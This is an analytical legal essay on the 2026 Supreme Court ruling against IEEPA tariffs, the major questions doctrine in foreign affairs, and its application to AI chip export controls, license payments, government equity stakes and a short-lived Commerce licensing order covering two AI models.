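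On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" importation and lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", but never mentions tariffs or duties. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA's power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

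The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and that by the government's own account the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. The student loan plan that the Court struck down under the doctrine in 2023 was worth $430 billion. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

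Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito, and wrote that the doctrine "does not apply in the foreign affairs context". According to the summary on Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, Thomas argued separately that the constitutional limits on delegation do not cover foreign commerce.

Three justices accepted a foreign affairs exemption, three rejected it for tariffs, and three did not need to decide, so no majority has yet answered the question Meyer and Sitaraman raised in 2023.

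Roberts does not cite Meyer and Sitaraman, but he reaches a similar result by different reasoning. They argued that judges cannot separate foreign measures from domestic ones. Roberts does not try to separate them, reasoning that in peacetime the tariff power belongs to Congress alone, so its effects abroad make no difference. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that some justices may have found a wider principle, which depends on which branch holds the power, not on whether foreign affairs are involved.

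Such a principle would spare judges the line-drawing, but it creates a problem for Meyer and Sitaraman, who hold that Congress has exclusive power over all foreign commerce. If so, sanctions and import bans depend on Congress's power as much as tariffs do, and the doctrine would also apply to these tools, which they wanted to protect. Roberts avoided this problem by stressing taxation and not deciding how the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers.

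Roberts also rejected an exemption for emergency statutes. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including the first, which Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress meant to keep a check on emergency declarations by giving itself a legislative veto in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as a post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explains. After the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress could end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

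### How the warnings fared

The ruling left the president other powers under IEEPA. The majority treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as plainly allowed, and gave the example of a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. Presidents have used these powers for decades, so the novelty test now helps to protect these powers. To that extent, Eitan Ezra was right in 2025 to call fears for presidential power misguided. First-time uses of IEEPA are less safe from legal challenge, especially those that build a whole regulatory system, as Trump's 2019 order on communications technology did.

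Meyer and Sitaraman also overstated the danger to the other trade statutes. Roberts cited Sections 232 and 301 as examples of Congress delegating tariff powers explicitly and within strict limits, although Section 232 is more open-ended than that suggests.

Meyer and Sitaraman's worst fear, that judges would rule by party, did not come true in the tariff case. Gorsuch and Barrett, both Trump appointees, voted against Trump's central economic policy. The evidence on ideology is less reassuring. Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad statutes generously when agencies imposed a vaccine rule, an eviction ban and emission limits, but now read one narrowly. Kagan replied that IEEPA, unlike those statutes, does not grant the power the president wanted. The dissenters, by contrast, had applied the major questions doctrine to Biden's policies but declined to apply it to Trump's.

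Meyer joined a scholars' brief against the tariffs in October 2025, two years after warning about judges who make foreign policy. The two positions are compatible in principle. The warning concerned judges who weigh a policy's importance for themselves, and Meyer and Sitaraman wrote explicitly in 2023 that courts may set aside executive action that conflicts with a statute's text. Kagan's opinion shows that a court could reach this result without the major questions doctrine. In practice the positions are harder to reconcile, because any successful lawsuit causes some of the harm described in 2023. A foreign government deciding whether to make a deal or wait for an American court does not care which method of interpretation the court will use.

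The unsigned Harvard Law Review note *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026) proposes the simpler answer of applying the doctrine without special leniency for foreign affairs. That leniency rests on the executive's speed, secrecy and expertise, which matter when a president freezes assets during a hostage crisis but much less when a president tries to rebuild domestic manufacturing. The note also describes how administrations present such measures to voters as industrial policy and to judges as foreign affairs.

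This argument is persuasive about the 2025 tariffs, but the note oversimplifies the history of Section 232. It describes uses of the section before the 2010s as generally limited responses to noneconomic crises abroad. Yet Meyer and Sitaraman point out that from the 1950s to the 1970s, presidents used the section and its predecessor to restrict oil imports and encourage domestic production. The proposal also accepts the first side of their dilemma, which looks more tolerable after *Learning Resources* than it did in 2023 because the Court left ordinary sanctions alone.

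Trump issued a new proclamation on the day of the ruling. The Harvard note cites it as a sign that the administration was still pursuing novel measures and would face more lawsuits. Kavanaugh thought other statutes could support most or all of the tariffs the Court had struck down. The majority declined to speculate, but noted that those statutes come with conditions. One allows a surcharge of at most 15 percent for 150 days. Others cap the rate at 50 percent, or require an investigation first. A president can still do a great deal under these statutes, but only within terms that Congress wrote for tariffs.

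## What the argument means for AI chips and AI models

Meyer and Sitaraman's joint articles mention chips and AI only as examples. Their 2025 article lists Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* lists semiconductor factories among the measures that they could not clearly classify as security or economic policy. They think judges could not either, and compare the problem to *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. The justices disagreed about whether the seizure was a military decision or a step in a labor dispute. Meyer and Sitaraman warn that the major questions doctrine invites "dozens of Youngstowns".

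Sitaraman has written more about AI with other co-authors. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Sitaraman describe the AI industry as a stack of layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications. They would govern it with tools from public-utility law, much as Sitaraman proposed for foreign platforms. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Alex Pascal and Sitaraman argue that the government should build its own AI capacity, partly because relying on a few private companies is a security risk.

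The 2023 article predates the disputes over chip payments and AI models. Applying its argument to them goes beyond what Meyer and Sitaraman wrote there.

### How the chip controls work

Export controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods and technology and forbid their export without a license. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. The act also applies overseas, as Cremean (2026) notes, partly through the foreign direct product rule, which can cover goods made abroad with American technology.

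Congress exempted these controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can change them without publishing a draft or taking comments. The exemption also covers the act's judicial review provisions, so challengers are mainly left to argue that a control is unconstitutional or that officials exceeded their statutory authority. Meyer and Sitaraman object that presidents who regulate alone escape the procedures that bind agencies, but in export control Congress has exempted the agency from those procedures too.

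In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip sales to China to address what CSIS's *Export Controls* calls "narrow national security concerns". The rule scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. A chip needed a license if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lowered the data rate of its chips for China without lowering their score, so BIS dropped the data-rate condition in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20.

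The Trump administration changed its policy on chip exports several times. In April 2025 it barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that summer it allowed them again. In May it rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had set limits on chip exports country by country. On December 8, according to JD Supra, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25 percent fee.

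The new policy took effect on January 15, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial. They now decide case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

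- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- the buyer will screen its customers, to keep out unauthorized remote users; and
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export.

The second condition looks like industrial policy, since it protects American buyers from a shortage. BIS defends it on security grounds, arguing that China's computing capacity should not overtake that of the United States. Both descriptions are accurate, which supports Meyer and Sitaraman's view that nobody can cleanly separate security measures from economic ones. The controls have since tightened again. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports new restrictions since mid-November, including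 on data centers in third countries that sell remote computing power to China.

### Paying for a license

The payments began with the H20. In 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and licenses followed. The president negotiated the share for the H200 in person. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that Trump asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25.

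It is hard to find a statute that allows the 15 percent arrangement. The Cato Institute points out that ECRA forbids BIS to charge fees for "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. That ban probably covers payments for approval too, since Congress can hardly have meant to forbid a small fee for reading an application and permit an enormous one for granting it. The Constitution also bars taxes on exports, though Cato thinks that objection is weaker for chips that go to China from a third country. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, saw no legal basis for the payment and, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), told the administration that the company would not pay.

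The 2026 tariff ruling makes the payments harder to defend. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, and a power to license exports doesn't seem to include one either. A court could therefore reject the payments through ordinary statutory interpretation, without deciding whether they raise a major question. Meyer and Sitaraman preferred this approach in 2023 because it stops the unlawful act and leaves the rest of the statute usable.

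The 25 percent share has a better legal footing. The January rule's summary of its conditions lists no payment, but the government adopted a tariff under Section 232 in parallel. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff applies to chips with the same performance thresholds as the rule. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, so those made in Taiwan have to enter the country as imports on their way to China. That appears to be how the government collects its share. Section 232 at least concerns charges on imports, but Congress wrote it for imports that threaten national security. Here the security concern is where the chips go next, so a broad security statute is serving an aim that Congress never considered.

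The policy's aim may have been revenue rather than security. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". The serious security case for selling China older American chips is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That case doesn't depend on a payment, and giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't make the sales safer. A high charge might reduce the number of chips sold, but a cap does that more directly, and the rule already has one. The Progressive Policy Institute made a similar objection to the 15 percent deal, arguing that such decisions should rest on security analysis and that revenue should play no part in them.

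Few people can challenge any of this in court. Eitel, in *Chip Challenge*, doubted that anyone except Nvidia and AMD could sue over the 15 percent deal, and saw no incentive for either to do so. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and valued that market at about $100 billion a year. The tariffs, by contrast, hurt thousands of importers, some of whom sued and won. Meyer and Sitaraman worried in 2023 about too many lawsuits. They gave less attention to bargains that benefit both parties but leave the risk with the public, which has nobody to sue on its behalf.

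Congress decided the question of fees in 2018. In late 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China investigated. Files released on November 19 showed that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. BigGo Finance reports that sales have been minimal because Beijing also restricts them.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, sent Teter the draft security conditions for the H200. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with American officials. The account comes from the committee's Republican majority, which favors stricter controls. If it is accurate, it is better evidence for Meyer and Sitaraman's claim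 about capture than most of what they offered in 2019, because the regulated company and its foreign customers commented on rules that the American public could not see in draft.

### The government as shareholder

Eichensehr and Deeks (2026) place the chip payments in a wider pattern in their forthcoming article, *National Security and the New Command Economy*. The Trump administration also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel and equity in companies that produce critical minerals. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the American chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares. The grants came mostly from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded semiconductor factories in the United States.

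Eichensehr and Deeks identify five roles that companies now play in security policy. Companies are essential to supply chains, enforce the government's rules, act as its proxies, make products that it trades in negotiations, and give it money in return for approvals. Eichensehr and Deeks trace the trend to administrations of both parties, but think Trump went further by giving the government a profit motive. An official deciding on a license may also be protecting the government's revenue or the value of its shares in a company. They call some of these arrangements illegal and expect many of the new roles to outlast the administration.

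Eichensehr and Deeks ask what happens to lawful and accountable government when the state relies on companies, while Meyer and Sitaraman ask whether Congress authorized the reliance. The Intel stake shows why both questions matter. Congress voted in 2022 to fund chip factories, so Meyer and Sitaraman were somewhat too pessimistic about its willingness to legislate. But it voted for grants, and the executive turned them into ownership. Sitaraman favors public investment and public provision, so he need not object to the government owning shares. Under his joint argument with Meyer, the problem is that the president negotiated ownership company by company, without a statute setting out when the government should buy shares, how it should vote them or when it should sell. Trump has since said he has thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, whose licenses his administration grants.

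### From chips to models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used ECRA to send the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day.

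BIS used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. It had used such letters for chips, including Nvidia's, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The government had not publicly explained its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was a reported way to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and shared by other models.

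Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence uses. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, finds that neither fits well. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner.

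The harder problem is whether anyone exported anything. Under BIS rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A user of Fable 5, however, receives answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds by analogy that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

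A customer sued on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls. The case is awkward for Meyer and Sitaraman because the methods they recommended to courts in 2023 lead to different results. A court that looked for authorization at a higher level of generality, as one method suggests, might uphold the letter, since Congress clearly authorized interim controls on dangerous new technology. A court that used an ordinary reading of "export" and "release" would probably strike down much of it. The major questions doctrine could defeat the letter too, since the action was novel and significant, but it might also deny Commerce the power in a case where the danger was real. The ordinary reading seems best. It would leave Commerce free to control the weights themselves, which are much closer to what export law has always covered.

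The letter also seemed inconsistent with the administration's stated policy. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, and a second article in Just Security argued that Trump would have needed an existing or new statute to impose it. After June 12, companies had reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

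China's controls on AI exports are more open in one respect, because the government publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to users. Any exporter can read the list, whereas Commerce sent its letter privately to one company. But ministries write the catalogue, and Meyer and Sitaraman want an elected legislature to decide what the executive may restrict.

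### The case for executive discretion

AI gives defenders of executive power a stronger case than trade agreements did. A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, and if someone then finds that it helps attackers break into power grids, waiting a month to act could be disastrous. Alan Rozenshtein, who thought the legal basis for the June order was at least plausible, explained in Lawfare that "is informed" letters exist to avoid the delay of ordinary rulemaking. Secrecy can also matter, because a public account of a jailbreak would teach people to use it. The technology also changes faster than statutes. Nvidia designed around the 2022 thresholds within months, and if Congress had written those numbers into law, BIS could not have responded with a new rule a year later.

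Meyer and Sitaraman's distinction between emergencies and other matters would allow a fast order against a dangerous model, but it gives little support to a four-year-old chip policy or to months of bargaining over a percentage. They approved of a bill that would have put security tariffs to a quick vote in Congress. A similar law for AI could let Commerce suspend a model immediately but require a vote to extend the suspension beyond a few weeks. Such a law need not have hindered the June controls, which lasted 18 days.

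On secrecy, Meyer and Sitaraman would reply that a government can hide a technical flaw without hiding the law it relies on. Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, and publishing its legal grounds would not have helped attackers. The usual claim about expertise also looks weaker after Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

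On technical change, the 2023 article separates the question of how precisely Congress should write a statute from the question of who holds the power. Congress could leave performance thresholds to BIS and still decide larger matters, such as whether access to a model is an export, whether the government may take payment for a license, and how long a secret order may last. This is the right division of labor, but it has limits. ECRA's rule on fees was already precise, and it did not stop the president from asking for half the proceeds. To work, a clearer statute would also have to give someone other than the companies making the deal a right to enforce it.
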